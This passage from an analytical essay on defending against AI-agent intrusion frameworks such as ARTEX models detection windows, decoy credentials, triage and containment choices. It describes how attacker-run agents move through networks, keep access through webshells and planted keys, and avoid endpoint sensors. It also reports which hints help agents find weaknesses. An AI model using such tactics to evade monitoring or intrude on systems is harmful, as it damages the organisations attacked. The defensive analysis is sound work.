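Those extra entries are one reason to expect agents to be easier to notice than careful people. Tracebit tested this with canaries, which are decoy credentials or resources with no legitimate use, so any contact with them is suspicious. It ran ARTEX 59 times in Amazon's cloud, and the agents touched a canary in every run, usually within five minutes. Given that result, the true detection rate in that environment is very likely above 95%.

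That applies only to environments like the one built by Tracebit, which sells canaries. The test also lacked a human comparison group, which matters because people fall for decoys too. Companies bought decoys for that reason before AI agents existed. The test is good evidence that ARTEX is careless by default, but nobody has measured how much more careless it is than a person.

Kutscher describes human spies who hid in network devices that cannot run an endpoint sensor and stayed for nearly 400 days. ARTEX is too new for anyone to know whether it can do the same. At the beginning of December 2026 it had been public for about 130 days, barely longer than Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage. If a spy used it quietly in September and was no easier to find than usual, the victim would probably not know yet.

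Some of that stealth could come from the operator. Trent points out that Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to find machines without CrowdStrike's sensor rather than defeat it. An agent can do that search quickly, but the operator had to think of it.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests how much such guidance helps. They chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each weakness at least once. The researchers concluded that it had more difficulty recognising what was worth pursuing than doing the technical work. An experienced operator can supply that judgement, as Vapor Panda's did with the old authentication keys in the Greek case.

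Less skilled attackers also benefit. Geller reports that two of the four groups in CrowdStrike's October study used only simple harnesses and still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to scaling such campaigns was the token budget, not engineering difficulty. A beginner with money for tokens can now try far more targets, but still lacks the judgment to steer the agents when they miss something important. An expert using the same software has that judgment as well as the reach, and so is more dangerous to any particular organisation.

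## What happens to the detection window

How much an attacker's tempo matters depends on how long the defenders take. Within the detection window, W, between the first observable act and the harm, something has to raise an alert, someone has to work out whether the alert is a real attack (security teams call this triage), and someone has to contain the attack. The defence succeeds only if

detection time + triage time + containment time < W

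Triage time includes the time an alert waits before anyone opens it. A faster attacker shortens W, but analysts still read alerts at the same speed. Cisco Talos describes roughly the same inequality when it warns that frameworks like ARTEX can make it "impossible for human operators to identify, assess and react in time".

The length of W depends on the harm. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of an intrusion at an internet provider, where the attacker used CyberStrikeAI. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that the attacker was querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command Microsoft recovered, and had webshells on three more servers by the thirteenth minute. The intrusion was contained within a few hours. If the provider mainly wanted to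 keep its customers' records private, W was about seven minutes and the defence failed. If it feared losing its whole network, a few hours may have been quick enough. Microsoft's times cover only the activity it could observe, so W was longer if the attacker had left earlier traces.

Much of that intrusion ran in parallel, which shortens W even when no single agent works faster. One person would need two hours to finish four half-hour tasks, while four agents working at once would finish them in 30 minutes. Defenders who find an attacker still exploring one server therefore can't assume that the data on another is safe.

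### A three-hour path to privileged access

This example assumes that privileged access is the harm to prevent and that W is three hours, the upper limit of the FBI's figure for some ARTEX intrusions. Three hours is generous to the defenders because it assumes the attacker's first contact leaves a trace they could act on, and first contact is often an ordinary-looking request to a website. The defenders' times below are also assumptions.

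A team with analysts on duty gets an alert 30 minutes after the first usable trace. An analyst opens it 15 minutes later, needs 45 minutes to establish that the attack is real, and takes another 30 to isolate the machines and disable the accounts. The total is two hours, which leaves an hour to spare. If the first usable trace appears an hour or more into the attack, the team is too late.

Google's own cases vary even more. According to Tracebit, one attacker went from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and in another case this took 15 minutes. The team above would comfortably stop the four-hour attack if the use of the compromised account left a trace. In the 15-minute case, the attacker would have finished before the alert appeared.

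Suppose that nobody reads alerts until 8 a.m. The attack starts at 11 p.m., the alert appears at 11:30 p.m. and the attacker has privileged access by 2 a.m. The same analyst opens the alert at 8 a.m. and completes containment at 9:15 a.m., more than seven hours too late. Nearly all of the delay comes from the alert sitting unread. Even if triage and containment took no time, the team would still be six hours late.

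### An illustrative intrusion of 800 commands

A simple model separates the effects of speed and noise. Suppose an intrusion needs 800 commands and each independently has a 1% chance of raising an alert. These numbers do not come from any case. On average, the first alert comes after about 100 commands at any speed, when the attacker still has about 700 left to run.

| Commands an hour | Whole intrusion | First alert, on average | Time left after the first alert |
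|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 hours | 2.5 hours | 17.5 hours |
| 270 | 3 hours | 22 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 1,500 | 32 minutes | 4 minutes | 28 minutes |

Adam Meyers gave the figure of 40 for a person, Huntress counted 270 from victims' machines, and CrowdStrike reported a peak of 1,500, which may cover several networks at once.

Speed doesn't change the chance of an alert. In this model, at least one of the 800 commands raises an alert in 99.97% of intrusions at all three speeds. The first alert arrives sooner in clock time when the intrusion is faster, and seven eighths of the intrusion still remains at that point. But people do most of the triage and containment, so those steps don't speed up in proportion. The attacker's whole gain from speed therefore comes from the part of the inequality that depends on people.

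The first alert can also come much later than average. Half the time it comes by the 69th command, but in about one intrusion in twenty it takes roughly 300. At 270 commands an hour, the defenders would have less than two hours left in those cases.

The team that reads its alerts in the morning contains the intrusion at 9.15. An attacker who starts at 11 p.m. and enters 40 commands an hour has completed about 410 by then, even without stopping to sleep, so the team stops the intrusion halfway. At 270 commands an hour, the attacker finishes just before 2 a.m. An organisation could have had good results for years with the same sensors and working hours, and been unable to tell from its own records that those results depended on slow attackers.

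Wasted commands make an intrusion easier to detect. The effect is clearer with weaker sensors, because at a 1% chance per command an alert is almost certain anyway. If each command has a 0.1% chance of raising an alert, an intrusion of 800 commands raises at least one 55% of the time, while an agent that makes mistakes and needs 2,400 commands to get the same result raises one 91% of the time. The extra commands also slow the agent down. At 270 an hour, 2,400 commands take nearly nine hours, so this agent is only a little over twice as fast as a person who needs 800, although it enters commands almost seven times as quickly.

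### Where the model fails

Real alerts are not independent, because a detection rule that misses one command will usually miss similar ones. In the extreme case, all 800 commands are so similar that the rules catch either all of them or none. If the average chance of detection per command were still 1%, the chance of any alert during the whole intrusion would also be 1%, instead of nearly 100%. Agents vary their methods more than a script does, so they are probably some way from this extreme, but nobody has published data showing how far.

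Some stages of an intrusion are also more likely to raise alerts than others. Reading a public web page seldom raises one, whereas copying an organisation's password database should. Suppose the first 600 commands raise no alerts and each of the last 200 has a 4% chance of raising one, which gives the same average of 1%. The first alert then comes at about command 625. A person would need more than four hours for the remaining 175 commands, while an agent running 270 an hour would need 39 minutes. Late alerts were already a weakness against human attackers, but defenders usually still had several hours to respond.

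Some attackers prefer machines without sensors, which raise no endpoint alerts. If 700 of the 800 commands ran on such machines, the other 100 would have only a 63% chance of setting off an alert. Trent sensibly concludes that organisations should put sensors on the internal servers and old Linux machines they tend to leave out because those machines don't face the internet.

The model treats each command separately, but a detection rule can also count commands over time. Eight alerts from one account in three hours look like an attack, even if the same alerts spread over a week might look like small oddities. Under such a rule, speed does raise the attacker's chance of discovery.

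### Signals that survive a change of tool

After the intrusion at the internet provider, the operator replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same server with a modified copy of ARTEX called "Hounded", according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). A rule based on either tool's name could have failed without anyone noticing. CrowdStrike's list of traces, which Trent repeats, includes a folder and cloud roles whose names derive from ARTEX, and those names are just as easy to change. Rules that match such names are still worth having, because they take little effort and rarely raise a false alarm.

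A detection signal stays useful longer when attackers have to give something up to remove it. Bursts of commands come from software that doesn't wait for a person to read each result. An attacker could slow the agents to 40 commands an hour, but the intrusion in the example would then take 20 hours. Simultaneous logins to many systems come from agents working in parallel, and rapid changes of method come from planners that react to failure. An attacker who gave up either the parallel agents or the planners would have something closer to an ordinary script.

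Microsoft found similar habits in seven other intrusions, at victims including a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. ThreatRoundup reports that these intrusions shared a way of naming tasks, a style of writing commands, and a tempo of trying, failing and fixing. Microsoft could not tie the seven to one operator or even to one tool. The tempo will probably last longer than the task names, which a developer can remove from the next version. Because Microsoft grouped the seven cases by these similarities, they show that the pattern recurs but not how many agent intrusions lack it.

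Lasting signals tend to be less precise. An administrator's maintenance script also runs in bursts, and a programmer's coding assistant also spends all day trying things, failing and fixing errors. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, Vehent (2026) therefore argues that detection has to combine weak signals. In the attacks on South Korean banks, requests came from dozens of addresses in several countries, and none looked abnormal by itself. A combination of signs gave the attack away: a single session touched unusually many customer records, the record numbers changed in a regular pattern, sensitive fields came back in bulk, and identical queries arrived from changing addresses.

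Combining signals reduces false alarms. If, for illustration, each of those four signals appears in 5% of ordinary sessions, and they are independent, all four appear together in one ordinary session in 160,000. In practice they overlap, so the false alarm rate would be higher. A business partner's software that downloads records every night, for example, might show three of them. Each extra signal a rule waits for also adds to detection time, and a regular pattern in the record numbers only becomes visible after a number of requests.

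The signals also have to come from the right logs, which for the ConnectWise attack were the cloud logs. Focused Hunts' *Storm-0940* (2026) advises defenders to look there for behaviour such as attackers giving themselves top-level administrator rights and adding new passwords to other applications. An intruder who wants lasting control of a cloud account will find it hard to avoid changes like these, whichever framework they use, and the cloud provider's audit logs can record them.

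Some of the signals that Trent proposes are less useful to a victim. One is parallelism, meaning a single controller working on many organisations at once. A company that is one of 200 targets sees only its own share of the activity, so this signal mostly helps cloud providers and security companies with many customers. Another is the huge volume of text that planning agents send to a language model. That traffic normally runs between the attacker's server and the model's provider, where the victim can't see it. However, Vehent notes that GTIG has seen a China-linked group run its models inside a victim's own cloud environment, where the computing bill alone might attract attention.

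Decoy accounts and credentials avoid most false alarms. They also work however the attacker's tool is built, as long as it tries what it finds. When Tracebit ran agents in AntiFox, a renamed fork of ARTEX, agents using each of six language models touched its decoys.

### Measured detection and triage times

Tracebit timed those runs from the moment the agents started with limited access. The results are a vendor's test of its own product.

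| Model running in ARTEX | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
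| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | none |

An objective here means gaining higher privileges or reaching protected data. The times to the first decoy cover all runs, but the times to an objective cover only the successful ones, so the difference between the two columns is not the time left for triage and containment. For two of the models, the median time to an objective comes from a single run.

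Tracebit gives both times for one separate run, in which GLM-5.3 agents using another fork touched a decoy after 5 minutes 24 seconds and reached their first objective about 49 minutes later, at 54 minutes 18 seconds. The staffed team in the three-hour example needs 90 minutes from alert to containment, so it would have contained the attack too late despite the early alert. But those 90 minutes include 45 to establish that the attack is real, and a decoy alert should take far less time to confirm because it shows which account touched something that no employee uses. If confirmation took only five minutes, the total would be 50 minutes, still about a minute too long. Decoys may therefore save more time in triage than in detection, but the team would still have to open alerts or contain attacks faster.

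The detection windows in Tracebit's test were probably longer than they would be elsewhere. The company had planted nine traps meant to mislead the agents as well as expose them, such as a fake security report that labelled vulnerable resources as decoys. Agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without traps and in 11 of 59 with all nine. Traps that stopped so many runs very likely delayed some of the others. An organisation with one decoy and no other traps might get its alert just as early but have less time to act on it. The traps also appear to have prevented most of the harm before anyone responded. If that holds outside the vendor's own environment, it is a larger benefit than the early alert.

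Triage is harder when the evidence is ordinary log entries. In one of the Google cases that Tracebit relays, an ARTEX agent produced 240 log events while trying to use access to a database to take control of the server behind it. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need four hours, longer than some whole intrusions. Analysts group similar events, so the real time would be shorter, but they also have to find those 240 among everything else the systems recorded in that hour. Some agents alert defenders in ways no one planned for. In another of Google's cases, an agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 employees. Defenders were unlikely to have a detection rule for that, but a few employees would probably have asked the IT department about the email.

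Security companies offer AI tools for triage. Huntress says its AI agent, Athena, investigates every alert alongside its analysts, which is a claim about coverage rather than a measured triage time. If such a tool cut the staffed team's triage from 45 minutes to five, the total would fall from two hours to 80 minutes, short enough to beat the attacker if W is 90 minutes. The team that starts work at eight would finish at 8.35 instead of 9.15, still more than six hours after the attacker gained privileged access. Faster triage is of little use to that team unless the software runs through the night and can wake someone or cut off access itself.

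## What changes in incident response

Most of the published advice on agentic offensive frameworks covers work that has to be finished before an attack, and only a small part covers what to do during one. The work done beforehand also protects an organisation at night, when nobody is reading the alerts.

### What each measure interrupts

Google presents its October post as guidance on fixing the weaknesses that attackers use. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) describes the cases behind Google's warnings, which date from late August onwards. In these cases, agents moved through networks, exploited databases and prepared data for theft. GTIG and Mandiant compared the frameworks with Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, two older penetration-testing tools that attackers also adopted. The comparison suggests that much of what defenders learned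 from those tools still applies.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 30 November, names Google's post as a resource and adds its own short list of measures. The alert is also useful as evidence because CISA has itself responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, though it doesn't give a count.

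The first measures on CISA's list are to take systems off the open internet where possible and patch the rest promptly, starting with the most dangerous flaws. Both steps interrupt an attack at reconnaissance or initial access. Removing a system is more dependable, because software like exploit_agent can use a new patch to develop an attack before many customers have installed the patch.

For credentials, CISA recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, in which a user signs in with a device or passkey that works only on the genuine site, so a stolen password is not enough for initial access. This would not have stopped the successful part of the ConnectWise attack, because an application signs in with its own key and has no second factor. The relevant measure there is least privilege, which means giving every account and application only the access it needs. It interrupts privilege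 escalation and limits what an intruder can do with the first account.

Mandiant gave more specific advice on administrator accounts in March. *Proactive Preparation and Hardening Against Destructive Attacks* (McWhirt, Dhake and colleagues, 2026) covers defense against attackers who wipe or disable systems. McWhirt and Dhake also signed the October post. According to TechInformed, the guide recommends restricting access to the platforms IT staff use to manage large numbers of machines, and letting fewer accounts wipe devices remotely. These restrictions take effect at the last stage of an attack, when the intruder already has privileged access and is about to use it.

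Segmentation interrupts lateral movement by putting barriers between parts of a network. Responders need logs to know what to contain, though logging does not interrupt an intrusion by itself. CISA wants organisations to copy their logs to a separate system that an intruder cannot alter, and to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

During an attack, defenders contain it, preserve evidence such as copies of a machine's disk and memory, and then evict the intruder by removing every means of access. CISA asks organisations to name in advance the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", so that nobody has to find a manager to authorise them during the attack.

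### Investigating first or containing first

When a person breaks in by hand, response teams often watch quietly until they have listed every compromised machine and account, then remove the intruder from all of them in one coordinated step. They wait because an intruder who notices that one route has closed may switch to another, change tools so that the known traces no longer match, or delete evidence.

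Partial eviction is a danger with ARTEX too. The FBI lists several ways agents have kept their access, including webshells, remote-control software, new credentials attached to applications the victim had already approved, and keys the agents created in the victim's cloud. Resetting every employee's password would not remove any of these.

But mapping works only if investigators find routes faster than the intruder opens new ones. Suppose the intruder has F routes when the investigation starts and opens r more each hour, while investigators find c an hour. The map is complete after

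F / (c − r) hours

and never if r is as large as c. Take an intruder with four routes and a team that finds one every two hours. If the intruder opens one new route a day, the team finishes in just under nine hours. At one every four hours it needs 16, and at one every two hours it never catches up. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for ARTEX. Agents also tend to repeat themselves, so finding one of their webshells may make it easy to search for the rest, which would raise c.

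Containing first reduces r, ideally to zero, and lets the team do its mapping with the intruder shut out. Mandiant was leaning toward this approach before ARTEX existed. In the *M-Trends* report, Kutscher urged companies to move to "proactive containment before a minor alert becomes a catastrophic compromise".

A CISA exercise offers some practical support for containing first. CISA's red team attacks organisations with their permission, and the security company Security Arsenal summarised CISA's 2026 advisory on the results. One organisation isolated the affected systems before the testers could collect credentials and spread widely. Its staff then looked for remaining access instead of assuming the first isolation had been enough. The case shows that containing first can work, but it involved one organisation facing CISA's testers, not criminals running ARTEX, so it doesn't show how often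 the approach would succeed against agents.

### One intrusion, hour by hour

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unit 42 investigation in which an attacker with autonomous agents breached a company's network within hours. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells incident response services. The example below is invented, but it uses methods from the FBI's list and the FBI's limit of three hours to privileged access.

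Agents begin testing a company's supplier portal at 9:00 and have installed a webshell on its server by 9:45. The server's endpoint sensor raises an alert at 10:00. At 10:15 the agents copy a cloud key stored on the server and start using it from outside. An analyst confirms the intrusion at 10:30 but knows only about the webshell, not the stolen key. The table compares three responses from that point.

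| Time | Map first | Isolate the server only | Isolate the server and cancel every key stored on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30–11:00 | Investigators study the webshell | Server isolated at 10:35; agents continue with the cloud key | Server isolated at 10:35, keys cancelled by 10:50; agents have no working route |
| 11:00–12:00 | Agents add a credential to a cloud application at 11:00 and gain privileged access at 11:45 | The same | Investigators search the cloud logs for anything the agents left |
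| 12:00–14:00 | Agents copy customer records; investigators find the stolen key and the added credential | Agents copy customer records; the team believes the attack is over | The search continues; suppliers cannot use the portal |
| After 14:00 | The team removes every route at once | An alert from the cloud reopens the case | The portal returns at 17:00 with new keys |

If the team maps the intrusion before acting, it evicts the agents cleanly, but more than two hours after they gained privileged access. Mapping first would have been a good choice against a person. Huntress's command count was roughly seven times the human rate. A person who took seven times as long as the agents to get from the webshell to privileged access would have gained it at 23:45, almost ten hours after the team finished its map.

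Isolating only the server is the worst choice here because it stops the alerts but not the attack, so the team relaxes while the agents are still working in the cloud. The third response succeeds because the team treats every key on a compromised machine as stolen, without waiting for proof. It leaves the portal, and perhaps other applications that used the same keys, unavailable for most of a day.

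It also succeeds with only ten minutes to spare. If the analyst had needed 45 minutes instead of 30 to confirm the intrusion, the team would have cancelled the keys at 11:05, five minutes after the agents added their own credential. Searching the cloud logs is therefore as important as isolation, because a team that skips the search may leave an attacker's credential in place.

### Containment authorised in advance

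Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says that an alert may take seconds, but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). Organisations can remove that hour by making the decision beforehand and letting software carry it out. CISA also advises preapproving actions, but has designated people perform them.

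Whether it is wise depends on the action. The table gives a reasonable division, though the details would vary between organisations.

| Action | Can the organisation undo it? | Cost of a false alarm | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a user's sessions | The user signs in again | Minutes | Automatic |
| Isolate an employee's computer | Yes, within minutes | One person's work | Automatic |
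| Disable an administrator account | Yes, if another administrator can still sign in | Maintenance stops | Automatic, with a protected emergency account |
| Cancel a key that several applications share | No, each application needs a new one | Those applications stop | The applications' owner, in advance or by telephone |
| Take a production system offline | Yes, but restarting may take hours | Lost business or an interrupted public service | A named executive on call |
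| Wipe and rebuild a machine | No, and it destroys evidence | Lost data | A person, after investigation |

A simple rule shows why the same alert can justify one action and not another. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm that containment would prevent, and C the cost of the disruption. Acting automatically makes sense if

p × H > C

If isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work and could prevent $200,000 of harm, the rule favours isolation when more than one alert in 1,000 is real. If stopping the ordering system costs $500,000 and could prevent $2 million of harm, more than one alert in four must be real. An alert from a decoy credential might meet that standard, but one from a burst of commands probably would not.

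The calculation leaves out false alarms that attackers can cause on purpose. If a rule had disabled each account after repeated failures, Storm-0940's password guessing before the ConnectWise attack could have locked out 327 users without one correct guess. Agents let attackers cause this kind of disruption with little effort. A safer trigger is an event that an outsider can't easily cause, such as the use of a decoy credential kept inside the network.

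Limiting the number of automatic actions also helps. If software can isolate only 20 machines an hour without a person's approval, one bad rule cannot stop the whole company. But in a real attack on 50 machines, 30 would have to wait for that approval. The organisation has to decide whether it would rather risk isolating healthy machines or leaving compromised ones connected.

The containment software is an attractive target because whoever controls it can isolate every machine in the company. A week after publishing their guide, McWhirt and colleagues added advice on the misuse of endpoint platforms. An organisation that lets such a platform act automatically should protect access to it at least as carefully as access to its administrator accounts.

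There is little public evidence on how automatic containment performs against ARTEX. The best is the FBI's report that endpoint protection blocked agents trying to reach domain controllers. Blocking a single action is the mildest form of containment, and a false alarm does little harm, so most organisations already let software do it. The FBI's cases don't show what would happen if software could also disable accounts or stop servers.

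Governments in Europe carried out a larger shutdown, though people ordered it and it came before any known attack. They took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters report. GTIG found that most of the supposed exploits published afterwards did not work, but one working exploit would have been enough for an attack, and officials had to decide whether to shut sites down before anyone had tested them.

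### Response firms at capacity

Many organisations have no response team and call in a specialist firm after a break-in. On 9 November NBC News reported that some organisations seeking emergency help had been turned away, though it did not say how many. EconoTimes attributed the claim to executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told NBC that demand had accelerated over the previous two months.

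Reuters later surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms. Guy Segal, who heads the Israeli response firm Sygnia, said the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. He also described an American company that agreed to pay a ransom and received the reply "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

Most of the firms reported large increases for October. Sygnia counted three times as many attacks as a year earlier. Kroll reported a rise of 72%, LevelBlue 60% and Booz Allen Hamilton 27%. Cisco found more than twice as many incidents as its average for 2026. GuidePoint Security reported a fivefold increase in calls from regular customers, but calls are a poor measure of break-ins. A victim who can't get help from one firm will call another, so a shortage of responders by itself raises the number of calls.

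Other firms had a calmer October. Rapid7's incident count rose by 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents over the previous October, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. If both Sophos figures cover the same work, each incident took about 23% more hours on average. A firm can therefore run short of staff without more break-ins, for instance if investigators have more activity to trace in each one.

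The survey also can't separate the effect of ARTEX from that of other events in October. EconoTimes notes that the reports of strain do not show that AI caused the wider workload. Several of the firms sell the services they describe as scarce, which gives them a commercial reason to report a rise. But firms lose revenue when they turn away customers, and some firms with the same incentive reported no rise, so the shortage is real, though its size and cause are uncertain.

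Palo Alto Networks expects the pressure to last. Jones (2026) reports in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that the company's researchers warn security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload. In the short term, a company with a retainer, a contract for help signed in advance, may get priority. The insurance broker Marsh warns that a responder's place on an insurer's approved list doesn't reserve any capacity for policyholders, so a company that relies on its cyber insurance for priority should check whether it has it.

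The shortage affects whether a victim should map an intrusion or contain it first. An outside firm would rarely arrive within three hours even in a quiet month, so the victim's own staff or software must contain a fast attack. Specialists are most useful afterwards, for finding what the intruder left behind. An organisation can wait two days for them if it has contained the attack and can manage without the isolated systems, but not if it planned to map first and the intruder is still active.

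### Removing identity attack paths

The security company SpecterOps wants defenders to remove the routes agents would take after gaining initial access. Kohler (2026), in *The FBI ARTEX Advisory and the Paths to Your Critical Systems*, argues that agents can map identity attack paths in hours, so defenders should map and cut them first. These paths are chains of permissions that lead from an ordinary account to a powerful one. For example, if a help-desk account can reset an administrator's password, anyone who controls the help-desk account could take over the administrator's account.

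The most valuable fixes are at choke points, where many paths meet. Suppose 1,000 employees' accounts can each reach a shared help-desk account that can reset three administrators' passwords. Removing the help desk's right to reset those passwords cuts all 3,000 paths. If 20 of the employees can also sign in to a backup server that stores one administrator's password, 20 paths remain, but the fix has still removed more than 99% of the total.

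Before the change in permissions, an intruder with one randomly chosen employee account would have been certain to find a path to an administrator. That single change cut the chance to 2%, but an intruder with 50 such accounts would still have a chance of about 64%. Agents are good at collecting accounts and searching directories exhaustively, so the few remaining paths matter more against them than against a person who tries one or two accounts.

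SpecterOps has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells BloodHound Enterprise, which finds paths to privileged accounts, though it also offers a free version. The argument doesn't depend on the product, because CISA's advice on least privilege leads to the same work. A clearer limit is that removing these paths protects data only if an intruder needs a privileged account to reach it. At the internet provider that Microsoft investigated, the attacker needed no administrator account and was reading subscriber records within seven minutes.

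### Machine-speed defence or good practice

Companies with automated products tend to argue that machine-speed attacks need an equally fast defence. Zorz gives the simplest version of the argument: people alone don't have time to respond to an intrusion that gets from foothold to data theft in minutes. For intrusions that fast, this is hard to dispute.

The products sold under this heading do different things. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) promotes a system that turns an article about a threat into exposure checks, detection rules and a ranked list of fixes. This helps defenders prepare faster but doesn't contain an attack. Darktrace, which sells automatic detection and response, considers containment at machine speed critical for defending AI systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict. It also warns that over-automation and misplaced trust can themselves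 become security risks.

Staff at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, write in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, that nearly everything they have seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes their view that none of the exploited weaknesses is new. The NCSC staff accept, however, that agents work faster, search more exhaustively and cost little to run.

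The NCSC has no product to sell and sees incidents in many sectors, so its assessment carries more weight than a vendor's. Martin notes, however, that the agency has long repeated this message, and an organisation that has always recommended the basics will readily find support for them in new cases. The agency's evidence is also selective. Organisations that neglect the basics are easier to break into, so they are likely to be over-represented among known incidents. Prompt patching could not have helped against the attack on DIVD, in which an agent used two zero-days, though segmentation might have limited the damage.

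"Can be prevented" is also truer of a single weakness than of a whole organisation. Each forgotten key or unprotected server has a known fix, but a large company has thousands of machines and accounts and will miss some. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warns that attackers can now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate. Roth's answer, "defensive minimalism", is to cut what outsiders can reach to the minimum that people need for their jobs, which leaves fewer things to protect. This seems more realistic than expecting every organisation to maintain everything perfectly.

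The NCSC envisions "blue" agents that would detect and contain breaches at machine speed, Futurescot reported in July. But David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, who co-wrote the November post, says such systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, from September, he quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. A defender's agent that crashes a server has caused the kind of damage it was supposed to prevent, and somebody has to answer for it, whereas an attacker whose agent does so may lose only a target.

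Most of the apparent disagreement is about which investment should come first. Good practice should come first, because it stops many attacks before anyone has to respond and causes no false alarms. Automatic containment is the better second investment for an organisation with no night staff, provided it starts with easily reversed actions, such as isolating an employee's computer. The case for autonomous agents with the authority to shut down production systems is the weakest at present.

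This order of priorities may not last. In early December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The November assessment covered the attacks the NCSC had seen by then, most of which apparently used cheap models and known weaknesses. If agents begin to find new flaws routinely, patching will prevent a smaller share of attacks, and organisations will depend more on segmentation and fast containment.
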